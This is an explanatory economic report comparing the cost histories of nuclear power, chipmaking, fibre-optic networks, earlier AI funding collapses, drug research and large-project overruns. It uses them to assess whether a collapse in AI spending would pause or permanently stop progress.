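The cost of American reactors nearly quadrupled between projects begun eight years apart. Data from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) cover only reactors finished by 1986, so they exclude the slowest projects. *Can America Build Nuclear Again*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reports costs of nearly $11,000 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars for plants completed after 1979, compared with about $1,000 in the 1960s. The 75 reactors in the CBO's table cost on average about three times their owners' first estimates. In *A reactor-level analysis of busbar costs for US nuclear plants, 1970-2005*, Koomey and Hultman (2007) studied the full cost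 of power from 99 American reactors and argued that any forecast far from the historical median needs more justification.

Grubler had no accounts for individual French reactors, so he inferred their costs from yearly spending and construction dates. An earlier version, *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000* (Grubler, 2009), compared years rather than reactor types and put the increase at about 3.5-fold. The true figure could be lower. *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, by Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, used figures that the French state auditor published in 2012 and found a smaller rise, along with some learning when builders repeated the same size and type of reactor.

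South Korea's costs, by contrast, have fallen. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those ever built, and found a continuous decline in Korea. Recent Korean plants cost roughly $2,000 per kilowatt, according to the country's own industry. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, a summary from the Breakthrough Institute, the pro-nuclear research group where Lovering and Nordhaus worked, attributes the decline to a single utility that designs, builds and runs every plant, and to the country's decision to import large foreign reactors at first instead of developing its own.

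### Was rising cost inevitable?

Nordhaus concludes in the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* that national policies and institutions drive the cost of reactors, and that nothing in the technology forces it up. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) disagree in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*. They argue that leaving out interest hides the cost of long construction, which is what went wrong, and that the early demonstration plants were too small to compare with later ones. They add that manufacturers sold some of the cheap American reactors of the mid-1960s at fixed prices, and that the Korean figures come from the utility and have not been independently audited. They also object that the French auditor left out €10 billion of engineering and labour. Adding that sum and the €23 billion of interest that the French utility reported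 raises the total from €73 billion to €106 billion.

The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Koomey and colleagues accept that each country has its own trend, and Lovering's data show costs rising from the 1970s in most of the countries studied. The Cato Institute's *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy* describes costs falling and then rising in Canada and West Germany, as they did in the United States but on a smaller scale. So costs did not have to rise as fast as they did in the United States, but long programmes with steadily falling costs are rare, and the one clear example rests on unaudited figures.

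People usually expect a factory or builder to get cheaper with practice. Engineers measure this as a learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time total capacity doubles. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) reports a learning rate of −115% for 107 American plants, which means that cost more than doubled with each doubling of capacity. Costs also rose within each of the four standard designs that American utilities built in large numbers, and for three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

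### How the costs grew

Eash-Gates and colleagues broke the cost of one common reactor design into 61 parts and tracked them from 1976 to 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72% of the increase, and equipment and materials for little of it. The causes listed in an official 1988 database were new safety rules, designs that kept changing to meet them, and workers tearing out and redoing finished work. Many projects made these problems more likely by starting construction before the design was finished. According to Koomey, in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, some utilities began building with as little as 10% of the design complete.

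Regulation was only part of the reason nuclear plants became more expensive. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute only some of that increase to safety rules. Grubler thinks safety played a small role in France, where the utility wanted bigger reactors, manufacturers wanted more French components, and the state nuclear agency wanted technological leadership. With each resulting design change, builders lost some of the benefit of their experience with a proven American design.

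Delays then added interest, which raises a plant's cost even if the builders buy nothing extra. Suppose a utility spends the same amount at the end of each year and its financing costs 10% a year, the real rate of return that the CBO assumed. Over 6 years, interest adds 29% to the overnight cost. Over 12 years, the average for American plants that were unfinished in 1979, it adds 78%.

The industry also loses skills and suppliers when orders stop. France slowed its programme after 1981 and stretched out the remaining work partly to keep its experienced workers. The United States had no new construction starts between 1977 and 2013, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA*. After construction resumed, the owners of the V.C. Summer project in South Carolina abandoned it in 2017, having spent $9 billion. Two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia, originally priced at $14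 billion, cost more than $30 billion. Eash-Gates and colleagues found that labour productivity at recent plants was up to 13 times lower than the industry expected. Lost experience is a plausible cause, but both projects also used a new design, so its contribution is unclear.

### Did the accident end American orders?

American utilities had already stopped ordering reactors by March 1979, when part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the accident from which many people date the industry's decline. Koomey reports that the last American order came in 1978 and that utilities later cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973. Hultman and Koomey (2013) calculate that 40% of all cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, finds that costs went from falling rapidly to rising rapidly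 in the late 1960s and 1970s.

Slower growth in demand was a large part of the problem. American electricity use grew about 7% a year until the 1973 oil shock and about 3% a year afterwards. Utilities like to have 15 to 20% more capacity than peak demand, but in 1975 they had 35% more and still had plants on order. Interest rates then rose to about 20% around 1980. A 1978 law also let independent companies sell power to the grid, which over time moved the risk of cost overruns from electricity customers to investors.

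Poberejsky and Gex (2024) take the opposite view, that the accident turned the public against nuclear power and halted the growth of the American fleet. The timing of orders counts against this, but the accident did affect plants already under construction. Utilities were trying to finish more than 40 reactors in 1979, and the CBO found that overruns on those exceeded 250% even without the extra interest. The accident also preceded 60% of the cancellations, though an unknown number of these might have happened anyway because the owners no longer needed the power. American developers cancelled 172 gigawatts of planned reactors, more than all the capacity they have built or now plan, according to Global Energy Monitor's *U.S. nuclear power cancellations outpace existing and future capacity* (2023).

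In France, the cost of nuclear power rose even though public opposition never changed government policy. Protests grew in the mid-1970s, but the rules stayed stable. Costs rose more slowly than in America, and France finished 58 reactors that supplied close to 80% of its electricity. The programme shrank because planners had ordered too many reactors. In 1973 an official commission expected the country to need 750 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2000, but the actual figure was 430. A determined state can therefore keep paying rising costs, at least until it has no use for more reactors.

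### Germany's exit, and a revival

Germany, by contrast, gave up reactors it had already paid for. The government agreed in 2000 to phase them out gradually, but Chancellor Angela Merkel extended their lives in 2010. In March 2011 a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima plant in Japan. Within days Merkel ordered Germany's oldest reactors to shut down, and parliament then set a deadline for the rest. The last three closed in April 2023. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2021) lists Japan among the countries that also cut their nuclear plans.

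Cost can't explain Germany's decision to close working plants, because most of the expense of nuclear power is construction and a finished reactor is cheap to run. In France, operating costs stayed flat at about €18 per megawatt-hour in 2008 prices. The accident also happened outside Germany and revealed no new fault in German reactors. But German voters had argued about nuclear power since the 1970s, and withdrawal was politically easier because no company had started building a reactor there for decades, so few jobs depended on building more.

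Reactor construction never stopped worldwide, and China now accounts for about half of the reactors being built. In the United States, a 2025 presidential order set a goal of having ten large reactors under construction by 2030, and Microsoft has agreed to buy electricity for its data centres from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner plans to restart. Long construction times are still an obstacle. Reactors that began operating in 2023 took an average of 10 years to build, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy and Climate Change Mitigation*.

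### The four questions, and what applies to data centres

| Question | American SST | Concorde | US nuclear power | French nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid? | Mostly the federal government | The British and French governments | Electricity customers, and later investors | A state-owned utility, which borrowed heavily |
| Who could refuse? | Congress, every year | Either government, at the price of a penalty, and the airlines | Utilities, regulators and lenders | A small group of officials and engineers |
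| What came back to the payer? | Nothing | Fares, but never the development cost | Decades of electricity | Close to 80% of the country's electricity |
| Did anyone carry on? | Yes, Britain, France and the Soviet Union | No | Yes, France and later Asia | Yes, mainly in Asia |

Concorde and French nuclear power got built because nobody could easily stop them, but a secure sponsor did not guarantee a market. Airlines turned down a faster aircraft because a slower one was much cheaper per seat. AI companies could meet the same problem if most customers settle for a cheap model that is good enough and too few buy the best one to cover its training costs.

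Like reactors, data centres are built on site with borrowed money, and they need permits and grid connections that neighbours can oppose. But most of the money goes on chips, which are made in factories. Koomey and colleagues draw this distinction for energy, contrasting reactors, which engineers tried to make cheaper by making each one bigger, with solar panels, which became cheaper as factories made more of them. A utility that waited a year to build a French reactor in the late 1970s paid about 5% more per kilowatt, whereas Epoch AI estimates that a company that waits a year to buy AI chips gets about 49% more computing per dollar.

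Ageing chips therefore add more to the cost of a late data centre than interest. At a 10% cost of capital, interest adds only about 5% to the cost of a data centre that takes two years to build, whereas chips that wait a year for power have to compete with newer ones that are 49% better value. Chips also wear out or become obsolete within years, while most American reactors still running date from before 1990. The United States kept its supply of nuclear electricity for decades after it stopped building reactors, but AI companies that stopped buying chips would soon have less computing power, although they would keep their trained models.

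Nuclear power and AI also both depend on guesses about demand. American and French utilities ordered reactors for growth in demand that never came, and were still finishing them ten years later. A data centre takes a year or two to build, so AI companies can correct a similar mistake much sooner, but their lenders would also see it sooner.

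## Chipmaking, telecoms and early AI research: progress after consolidation or a bust

A costly technology can still succeed after many of its backers leave, although the histories of colliders, Moon rockets and supersonic airliners suggest otherwise. Chips kept improving after most makers of advanced chips stopped competing, fibre-optic cable found users after investors lost fortunes on it, and AI eventually recovered after governments twice cut off much of its research funding.

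### Why each chip factory costs more than the last

A chip is a small piece of silicon that holds up to billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. Chipmakers build many chips at once on a thin, round slice of silicon called a wafer. They project a pattern of light onto the wafer's coated surface, a step called lithography, then etch the pattern in, and repeat this for each layer. Each generation of smaller transistors is called a node.

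Flamm (2018), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, reduces the economics to one line:

cost per transistor = processing cost per unit area of silicon × area per transistor

A new node traditionally made the smallest feature 30% narrower, which halved the area of a transistor (0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5). If processing costs stayed level, the cost per transistor would also halve, falling 21% a year with a new node every three years and almost 30% a year with one every two.

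Processing costs rise because finer patterns need more exact machines and more steps. Light of a shorter wavelength can print finer lines, but lithography was stuck for years at 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Chipmakers printed finer lines with that light by putting liquid between the lens and the wafer and by exposing the same layer several times, which takes more machine time. The next wavelength, 13.5 nanometres, called extreme ultraviolet (EUV), required new light sources and optics. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. According to heise online's *Lithography systems*, a standard one costs €170 million to €200 million and the newest type about €350 million.

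A leading chip factory cost a few million dollars in the late 1960s and now costs $10 billion to $20 billion or more, according to *From Moore's Law to Market Rivalry* by ICLE, a think tank that argues against antitrust action in the industry. Neil Thompson and Svenja Spanuth, in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, put the recent increase at 11% a year, or 13% including the cost of developing the manufacturing process. Even at 13%, the cost takes nearly six years to double, longer than the four years chipmakers joke about.

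### From about 25 firms to three

The chip market grew only about 5% a year between 1996 and 2016, so sales alone could not cover costs that were rising by 13%. The survivors made up the difference by taking the customers of firms that left. Thompson and Spanuth count 25 companies with a leading-edge factory in 2002–03 and four by 2014–16. If the companies had split the market equally, each one's share would have grown from 4% to 25%, or about 14% a year. Add the 5% market growth, and the average survivor could afford the next factory. (Another count, in SVMI's *Foundry Wars Begin*, gives 18 companies in 2001, so the decline may have been less steep.)

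The fourth company, GlobalFoundries, stopped developing 7-nanometer chips in 2018. IEEE Spectrum's *GlobalFoundries Halts 7-Nanometer Chip Development* reports that the company had already installed at least one EUV machine but found too few customers who needed the most advanced chips. That left Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese contract chipmaker TSMC. The market-research firm Yole Group lists the same three as the only remaining competitors.

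Thompson and Spanuth calculated that if the trends of the time continued, the market could support only one leading chipmaker by sometime between 2026 and 2032. They offered this as proof that the trends couldn't last. At the end of 2026 there are still three, partly because the market grew faster than they assumed. Worldwide chip sales rose from about $340 billion in 2016 to about $630 billion in 2024, or roughly 8% a year. Political support also helped, as the US government bought a stake in Intel in 2025.

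### The larger wafer that never came

Many manufacturing steps treat a whole wafer at once, so a larger wafer spreads their cost over more chips. Chipmakers had repeatedly moved to larger wafers to offset rising processing costs, most recently around 2002, when they adopted wafers 300 mm across. A 450 mm wafer would have had 2.25 times the area. In *Intel, Samsung, TSMC Reach Agreement for 450mm Wafer Manufacturing Transition* (2008), the three companies set 2012 as the target for starting the move to 450 mm.

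Equipment makers had little reason to want 450mm wafers. Memory-chip makers refused to switch, so equipment makers would have had to develop two sets of machines and sell the new set to a handful of buyers. *What Happened To 450mm?* (LaPedus, Sperling and Derbyshire) quotes a Lam Research executive who said he was investing heavily "to cut my market size in half". Lithography would have gained little from larger wafers, because the machines expose a wafer one small area at a time.

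In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Shang-Yi Chiang* (2022), TSMC's former head of research explains why his company also turned against the plan for 450 mm wafers. Chiang thought that large firms promoted bigger wafers mainly to squeeze out smaller firms, and TSMC was now smaller than both of its remaining rivals, Intel and Samsung. TSMC had 6,000 research engineers, and he guessed that Intel had 8,000. If 450 mm wafers tied up 3,000 at each company, TSMC would have 3,000 left for everything else and Intel would have 5,000. In July 2013 TSMC told both rivals that it had other priorities.

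Chiang remembers this as the end of the project, but it ended later. Intel pulled back in 2014, when it had a new factory building sitting empty, according to the industry site SemiWiki. By 2017 the joint research consortium was winding down, according to *No Sign of 450mm on the Horizon* (McGrath, 2017). The industry therefore lost its usual way of holding down processing costs and had to rely on smaller transistors alone. Flamm's figures suggest that processing costs could rise by up to 61% per node before transistors stopped getting cheaper, because Intel's area per transistor shrank by an average of 38% at each node from 2002 to 2012.

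### Why chips kept improving

The three companies that dropped the larger wafer did help pay for EUV. ASML (2012) announced that they would contribute €1.38 billion to its research over five years and buy 23% of the company for €3.85 billion, though the money for the shares went to ASML's other shareholders. All three stood to benefit from finer printing, whereas larger wafers favoured whichever was biggest. Chipmakers began using EUV machines for mass production in 2019, after 20 years of development, according to ASML's *A 20-year dream becomes reality*. ASML no longer needs this kind of help. It spent €4.7 billion on research in 2025 alone, from sales of €32.7 billion (ASML, 2026).

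TSMC solved a similar problem for factories. Since 1987 it has manufactured chips that other companies design, so one factory can serve Apple, AMD, Nvidia and many smaller firms at once, and their payments fund the next factory. ICLE reports that TSMC's capital spending has run at 30–50% of its revenue since 2009. Few AI developers could fund their expansion from revenue in this way, and much of their spending still depends on outside investors.

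Having more than one company at the frontier also mattered. Intel led the industry for decades, then took five years instead of two to reach its next node. TSMC overtook it in 2018. Paolo Gargini, who led the industry's technology roadmap, told Communications of the ACM that two leading manufacturers are enough and three are great. In the same article, Willy Shih of Harvard Business School worried that so much of the world's advanced capacity was in three TSMC factories in Taiwan. Both can be right, because competition protects the industry against one company's mistakes but not against an earthquake or a war.

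TSMC developed a new way of packaging chips years before it found a large market for it. Around 2009 Chiang obtained 400 engineers and $100 million of equipment to develop a way of putting a graphics processor and its memory side by side on a piece of silicon, so that data could travel between them much faster. Nvidia liked it but didn't buy it. One customer ordered only 50 wafers a month, and Chiang told the Computer History Museum that he became a joke inside the company. A Qualcomm executive then told him he would pay one cent per square millimetre for such packaging, but TSMC's version cost seven. TSMC made a cheaper, less capable version, which helped it win Apple's business. The original design later found its large market in AI chips.

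Progress became slower and less even. Intel's two-year rhythm ended in 2014, and Flamm finds signs of a slowdown in the prices of the highest-volume chips. Thompson and Spanuth report that general-purpose processors improved by 48% a year at their peak but by only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. Consolidation may not be the cause, because engineers were also running into physical limits such as overheating. Buyers whose problems suited specialised chips avoided much of the slowdown by switching to them. The performance per dollar of AI chips now improves by about 49% a year, close to the peak rate for general-purpose processors.

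### The fibre boom and what it left behind

The telecoms industry crashed rather than consolidating gradually. A 1996 law opened American telephone markets to competition, and new companies raced to build long-distance networks of optical fibre, thin glass strands that carry data as pulses of light. Over about five years the industry invested more than $500 billion, most of it borrowed.

Much of the case for lending rested on the false claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Executives at WorldCom, one of the largest carriers, made the claim, and the US Department of Commerce repeated it in 1998. At that rate, traffic would grow about 12.5-fold in a year and nearly 25,000-fold in four. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T Labs worked out from the available data that traffic was doubling roughly once a year, or growing 16-fold in four years. Meanwhile, engineers were learning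 to send dozens of colours of light down a single fibre, so each cable could carry far more than its builders had planned.

Digging a trench costs much more than the fibre laid in it, so companies had installed many spare strands. By common estimates they were using less than 5% of their fibre when the money ran out. Prices collapsed, and firms that had borrowed against future traffic couldn't pay the interest. Global Crossing failed in January 2002 with about $12 billion of debt. WorldCom followed in July, after admitting to billions of dollars of false accounting, in what was then the largest American bankruptcy.

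The cable stayed in the ground and passed to new owners. A Singaporean company bought 61.5% of Global Crossing for $250 million, and buyers of other failed networks got similar bargains, so they could sell capacity cheaply and still cover their costs. Internet traffic grew throughout the crash. Google and others later acquired idle fibre, and online video took up much of the spare capacity after 2005. Equipment makers fared much worse. Corning, the leading producer of fibre, lost about 99% of its stock-market value between 2000 and 2002. Few companies built new long-distance routes in the United States for around a decade.

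The chips left behind by an AI crash would lose value faster than the fibre left by the telecoms crash. Fibre lasts for decades, and new equipment at each end makes an old cable faster. Chips can't be upgraded this way. At the current rate of improvement, 49% a year, a chip that sat unused for five years would compete with chips offering about seven times as much computing for the same money (1.49⁵ ≈ 7.3). Buildings and grid connections would keep their value better. Creditors of a failed AI company would have to rent out its chips quickly, probably at low rates, which would help the next users for a few years rather than for twenty.

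Most of the fibre laid in the telecoms boom was idle from the start, while AI companies want more chips than they can get, according to Epoch AI. That makes a glut less likely for now, although demand financed by investors can disappear if they stop funding it.

### Two collapses in AI funding

AI researchers have lost their funding before, beginning with those working on machine translation. In 1966 a committee advising US government agencies concluded that computers translated more slowly, less accurately and at greater cost than people, and the agencies cut off nearly all their funding for the research.

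A wider collapse followed in the 1970s. Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, for an outside assessment of AI. In his 1973 report, he accepted two kinds of work, practical automation and computer models of the brain, but found the attempt to connect them through general-purpose robots disappointing. His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. A program that chooses among 10 options at every step has 10 billion possible sequences to consider after 10 steps, and a computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further, so extra computing power could not make such methods practical. The council cut its support for AI, and only a few British universities, including Edinburgh, kept substantial AI groups.

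In the United States, most of the money for early AI research came from DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency. For years DARPA had let leading laboratories choose their own projects, but from 1969 Congress pressed it to fund only work with a clear military use. In 1976 it ended a five-year speech recognition programme that had cost about $15 million, even though, as with Apollo, the programme had met its main target. Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy system could recognise about 1,000 words, but only in sentences that followed a restrictive grammar.

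Funding returned within a decade, partly because companies had found a use for AI in expert systems, which were programs built from if–then rules that engineers collected from human specialists. Digital Equipment Corporation used one to check that customers' computer orders had all the right parts, and by the mid-1980s it estimated savings of tens of millions of dollars a year. Foreign competition also helped revive funding. Japan began a large national project in 1982, and a year later DARPA responded with its own programme, as did the British government, which was funding AI again ten years after Lighthill's report.

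The market for expert systems collapsed in the late 1980s. Large systems needed constant rewriting as products changed, and they failed on cases that their rules did not cover. Many ran on specialised computers costing tens of thousands of dollars, which lost their market in 1987 to cheaper general-purpose workstations. That year Jack Schwartz, the new head of DARPA's computing office, dismissed expert systems as clever programming and cut AI budgets sharply. Japan ended its project in 1992 without reaching its most ambitious goals.

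Other lines of work carried on with smaller budgets or under different names. IBM had funded research on statistical speech recognition since the early 1970s. In the 1990s researchers at AT&T's Bell Labs trained neural networks, programs that learn from examples rather than following written rules, to read handwritten cheques, and banks used them. These networks needed more computing than most researchers could afford. In 2012 a University of Toronto team trained one on two graphics cards made for video games and won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Large investment in AI followed, about 25 years after the expert-systems market collapsed.

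The long gap is slightly misleading, because expert systems, the approach that had failed, never regained their place. Researchers resumed work on the same goals with a different method, which had been too expensive in the 1980s. Buyers of office computers, phones and games had paid for most of the cheaper computing that made it possible. At 48% a year, computing per dollar improves about fiftyfold in a decade, so even an AI laboratory that lost its budget could return ten years later to far better machines.

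### What separates a pause from a lasting stop

| Question | Chipmaking | Fibre networks | AI in the 1970s | Expert systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid? | Chip buyers, through the manufacturers' revenue | Lenders and shareholders | The US and British governments | Companies, and DARPA |
| Who could refuse? | Each manufacturer and its customers, at every node | Lenders, whenever a company needed new loans | DARPA and a British research council | Corporate customers, and DARPA |
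| What came back to the payer? | Enough to pay for the next node | Very little, though later owners got cheap capacity | Knowledge, but few working products | Real savings at some companies, with high upkeep |
| Did anyone carry on? | Yes, three firms | Yes, the buyers of bankrupt networks | Yes, a few universities and IBM | Yes, but with other methods |

Progress resumed where someone had a separate reason to pay for the technology it depended on. Gamers paid for the chips that revived neural networks, and European governments paid for the collider that found the Higgs boson. Nobody else wanted a Saturn V rocket or a Concorde. It also helped if the original obstacle shrank in the meantime. Computing became cheaper and internet users filled the empty fibre, but supersonic aircraft still burn too much fuel, and American reactors became even harder to build as experienced workers left. This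 explanation is a reasonable guess, but it rests on a few hand-picked cases and has not been tested.

By that standard, an AI crash today looks more likely to cause a pause than a permanent stop, since the surviving developers could carry on and researchers could keep improving methods on a smaller budget. But AI may no longer be able to rely on demand from other industries to make chips cheaper. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* argues that AI demand is now the economic reason for each new generation of chips, and that without it, progress in the most advanced chips would have been much more limited. If so, a collapse in AI spending would also slow the hardware improvement that helped the field recover last time.

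## What comparisons across many technologies show

People remember the histories of colliders, airliners, reactors and chips partly because something dramatic happened in each. Researchers have also compared many technologies at once. Economists have measured how much research it takes to keep whole fields advancing, and management scholars have recorded how far thousands of large projects ran over budget. These studies show that rising costs are normal, even in fields that keep advancing, but they provide much less evidence about how often a technology stops.

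### Each step takes more research

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple identity:

growth = research productivity × number of researchers

For chips, growth means the rise in the number of transistors on a chip, which has doubled about every two years, or 35% a year, since 1971. To count researchers, the economists added up the research spending of 30 chipmakers and 11 equipment makers and divided it by the typical income of a graduate to get the number of people the money could have hired. That number rose 18-fold while chips improved at a roughly constant rate, so each researcher contributed about an eighteenth as much in 2014 as in 1971. The size of the fall depends on whose spending is included, but even the most conservative estimate is 8-fold.

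The pattern holds in most of the other fields they studied. The crop ranges in the table come from narrow and broad definitions of crop research.

| Field | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | Diminishing returns (β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | −6.2% to −9.9% | 4.5 to 7.2 |
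| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | −3.4% to +1.3% | 2.5 to −0.9 |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | not calculated |

The last column, β, is the yearly fall in research productivity divided by the yearly rate of progress. For chips it is 7% ÷ 35% = 0.2. Each doubling of chip density raised the research needed to sustain the same rate of progress by only about 15% (2^0.2 ≈ 1.15), though 21 doublings raised it about 18-fold. In the economy as a whole, each doubling of productivity raises the research needed about tenfold. Chips advanced so quickly because their returns diminished slowly and because demand for computing justified ever more research.

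One objection is that chip and crop researchers also worked on goals that these measures miss, such as saving energy or resisting drought. Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, accepts this but calculates that the share of corn research aimed at yields would have had to fall by 83 to 95% to explain the whole result, which seems implausible. Another objection comes from *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), which used 45 years of American patents and found that companies now get more patents for the same research effort. Their growth after allowing for patents, however, has declined. Patents are a crude measure of ideas, but the distinction between ideas and growth matters to anyone funding AI, because a developer could keep finding better methods while its sales grew more slowly.

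### What happens when research stops growing

Progress in chips depended on growth in research, so a freeze in research would have slowed it. In the model that Bloom and colleagues use, the slowdown is gradual:

pace after t years = original pace ÷ (1 + r × t)

Here r is the yearly growth rate of research before the freeze. For chips, r was 6.8%, so the pace would have halved after about 15 years.

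AI would probably slow much sooner, because its research effort has been growing far faster. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites an estimate that total staff at the frontier companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and Ho and colleagues estimated algorithmic progress at 2.8-fold a year. Together these give a β of roughly 0.7 to 1.1, well above the figure for chips but far below those for corn. The formula then implies that a freeze would halve the pace of algorithmic progress in 11 to 17 months.

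That figure is rough because the staff numbers include people who do no research and leave out the computing used for experiments, and the two estimates cover different years. But it is consistent with an earlier study described by Clancy, a 2020 thesis by Besiroglu that compared the number of authors publishing on areas of machine learning, such as computer vision, with progress on standard tests. The number of authors had risen about tenfold without any visible increase in the rate of progress.

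*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) finds that each breakthrough in AI, from the 2012 image-recognition network to large language models, opened up more ideas than the one before, and that researchers exhausted them faster. If so, the field depends more on the next breakthrough than a smooth average suggests. AI systems that do research could change this outlook entirely, since a company could then keep expanding its research effort without hiring more people. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) predicts that AI research will get harder but says automation could make this only a minor obstacle.

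### A hundredfold fall in drug research

The decline has been much worse in drug research. Jack Scannell and colleagues reported in a 2012 paper, described in Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2*, that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950, which is a hundredfold fall over 60 years. They called this trend Eroom's law, after "Moore" spelled backwards. Scannell later pointed out that it happened even though the tools of drug research had improved about as fast as computer chips, and DNA sequencing had improved faster.

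Yao (2021), in *Scannell et al. 2012 Nature Rev Drug Discov*, lists three of the paper's main explanations for the decline in drug R&D efficiency: new drugs have to improve on existing ones, regulators demand more evidence, and companies screen for chemicals that act on a single molecule despite understanding the diseases poorly. The first applies directly to AI, because a new model has to be better than older ones that have become cheap to use.

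The pharmaceutical industry kept developing drugs as costs rose. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024) puts the cost of a new drug at more than $3.5 billion and reports that efficiency has recently stabilised, but that the problem is probably not over. Drug companies could bear the rising cost because patents let them charge high prices for years. AI developers have much weaker protection, since rivals often match their models within months.

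### Projects that run over budget

Research costs rise over decades, but a single project can also far exceed its budget. Bent Flyvbjerg, a professor of management at Oxford, has collected the budgets and final costs of about 16,000 large projects in 136 countries. On average, nuclear plants cost 120% more than planned, hydroelectric dams 75% more, wind farms 13% more and solar farms 1% more, according to Inside Climate News' *What Lego—Yes, Lego—Can Teach Us About Avoiding Energy Project Boondoggles*. strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* reports that 91.5% of projects in the full database went over budget, over schedule or both.

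Flyvbjerg attributes the differences to modularity. A solar farm consists of thousands of identical factory-made panels, so its builders repeat the same small task and correct their mistakes early. Each nuclear plant has a largely separate design that has to work the first time.

Learning curves show the same contrast in prices. If the learning rate stays constant, the savings compound with each doubling of total output:

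cost after n doublings = original cost × (1 − learning rate)ⁿ

At a learning rate of 20%, for example, ten doublings cut the cost by almost 90%. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* notes that solar and wind power have followed such curves, and that reactors did too until about 1970. Regulation and public opposition then reduced the number of plants, which left fewer chances to try new designs on a small scale, and the learning rate for American reactors turned negative.

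### Where AI's parts fit

AI chips resemble solar panels in how quickly their price has fallen as production has grown. Computing per dollar has improved about 49% a year, which cuts the price of a unit of computing by about a third each year. The amount of new AI computing has grown about 2.5-fold a year, or 1.3 doublings. Together, these figures imply a learning rate of about 26%, meaning that the price falls about 26% with each doubling. The figures don't separate the effect of volume from design improvements that would have happened anyway. But if volume matters, a freeze in purchases would also slow the fall in prices.

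Data centres are harder to classify because they combine factory-made equipment with on-site construction. *The Great AI Infrastructure Buildout* (Ansar, Lezak and Wolf, 2026) compared the capacity the industry expected with what it delivered. In 2024 the main North American markets delivered about 58% of the expected capacity, and Asia 38%. The Asian figure exaggerates the gap because it compares one year's additions with the average needed each year until 2030, and building may speed up.

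Oxford Smith School's *35-50% of planned AI data centres are behind schedule* (2026) summarises the same research. That share is lower than the 91.5% in Flyvbjerg's database, although projects now on schedule can still fall behind. nPlan's *The Data Center Delivery Problem* reports that 88% of data-centre projects face delays before the foundations are in, and that a facility budgeted at $1 billion routinely costs $1.3 billion. But nPlan sells help with late projects, so it has a reason to stress the problem.

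Even large overruns on the building would matter less for an AI data centre than for a reactor. According to The Daily Star's *How Big Tech's $630b AI splurge will fall short*, a 100-megawatt AI data centre can cost more than $4 billion. About 70% of that goes on servers and graphics hardware, leaving about $1.2 billion for everything else. A 30% overrun on the non-hardware costs would raise the total by 9%, and an overrun equal to the nuclear average would raise it by 36%.

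The closest match for a training run in Flyvbjerg's data is an information technology (IT) project. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 types of project and found that IT had the most extreme overruns. Percival reports in *When IT Projects Go Wild* that about 41% of IT projects went over budget, compared with 97% of nuclear plants. But 18% of IT projects went more than 50% over, and those cost on average 453% more than planned. In the distribution that the researchers fitted, roughly half the projects that reach a given large overrun go on to double it. The average overrun therefore never stabilizes, because one more extreme overrun can always shift it.

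This risk is probably lower for training runs. Most of the cost is for computing over a planned period, and developers can use small trial runs to predict how a large one will perform. They can also stop when the money runs out and keep the partly trained model. A failed run is more likely to produce a disappointing model than an enormous bill, and that kind of failure would not appear in cost data.

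### Attractive technologies that people left alone

Some technologies stop because people decide against them, whatever they cost. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, collects cases in which someone could have gained a great deal from a technology but held back because of the possible harm to others. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three that it has investigated:

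- **Geoengineering**, which would cool the planet deliberately, for example by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts values the benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, but opposition has blocked even small experiments.
- **Nuclear power** in countries that restricted or abandoned it, at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion a year.
- **Vaccine challenge trials**, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers. AI Impacts estimates that earlier trials could have saved 100,000 to a million lives during the COVID-19 pandemic.

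The list also names 11 plausible cases that the group has not investigated, including airships and the genetic engineering of humans.

In the three main cases, strong social norms accounted for much of the restraint, often backed by regulators who would be blamed for a disaster but get little credit for a success. Norms can weaken quickly. After the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, papers on the subject increased more than 20-fold in two years.

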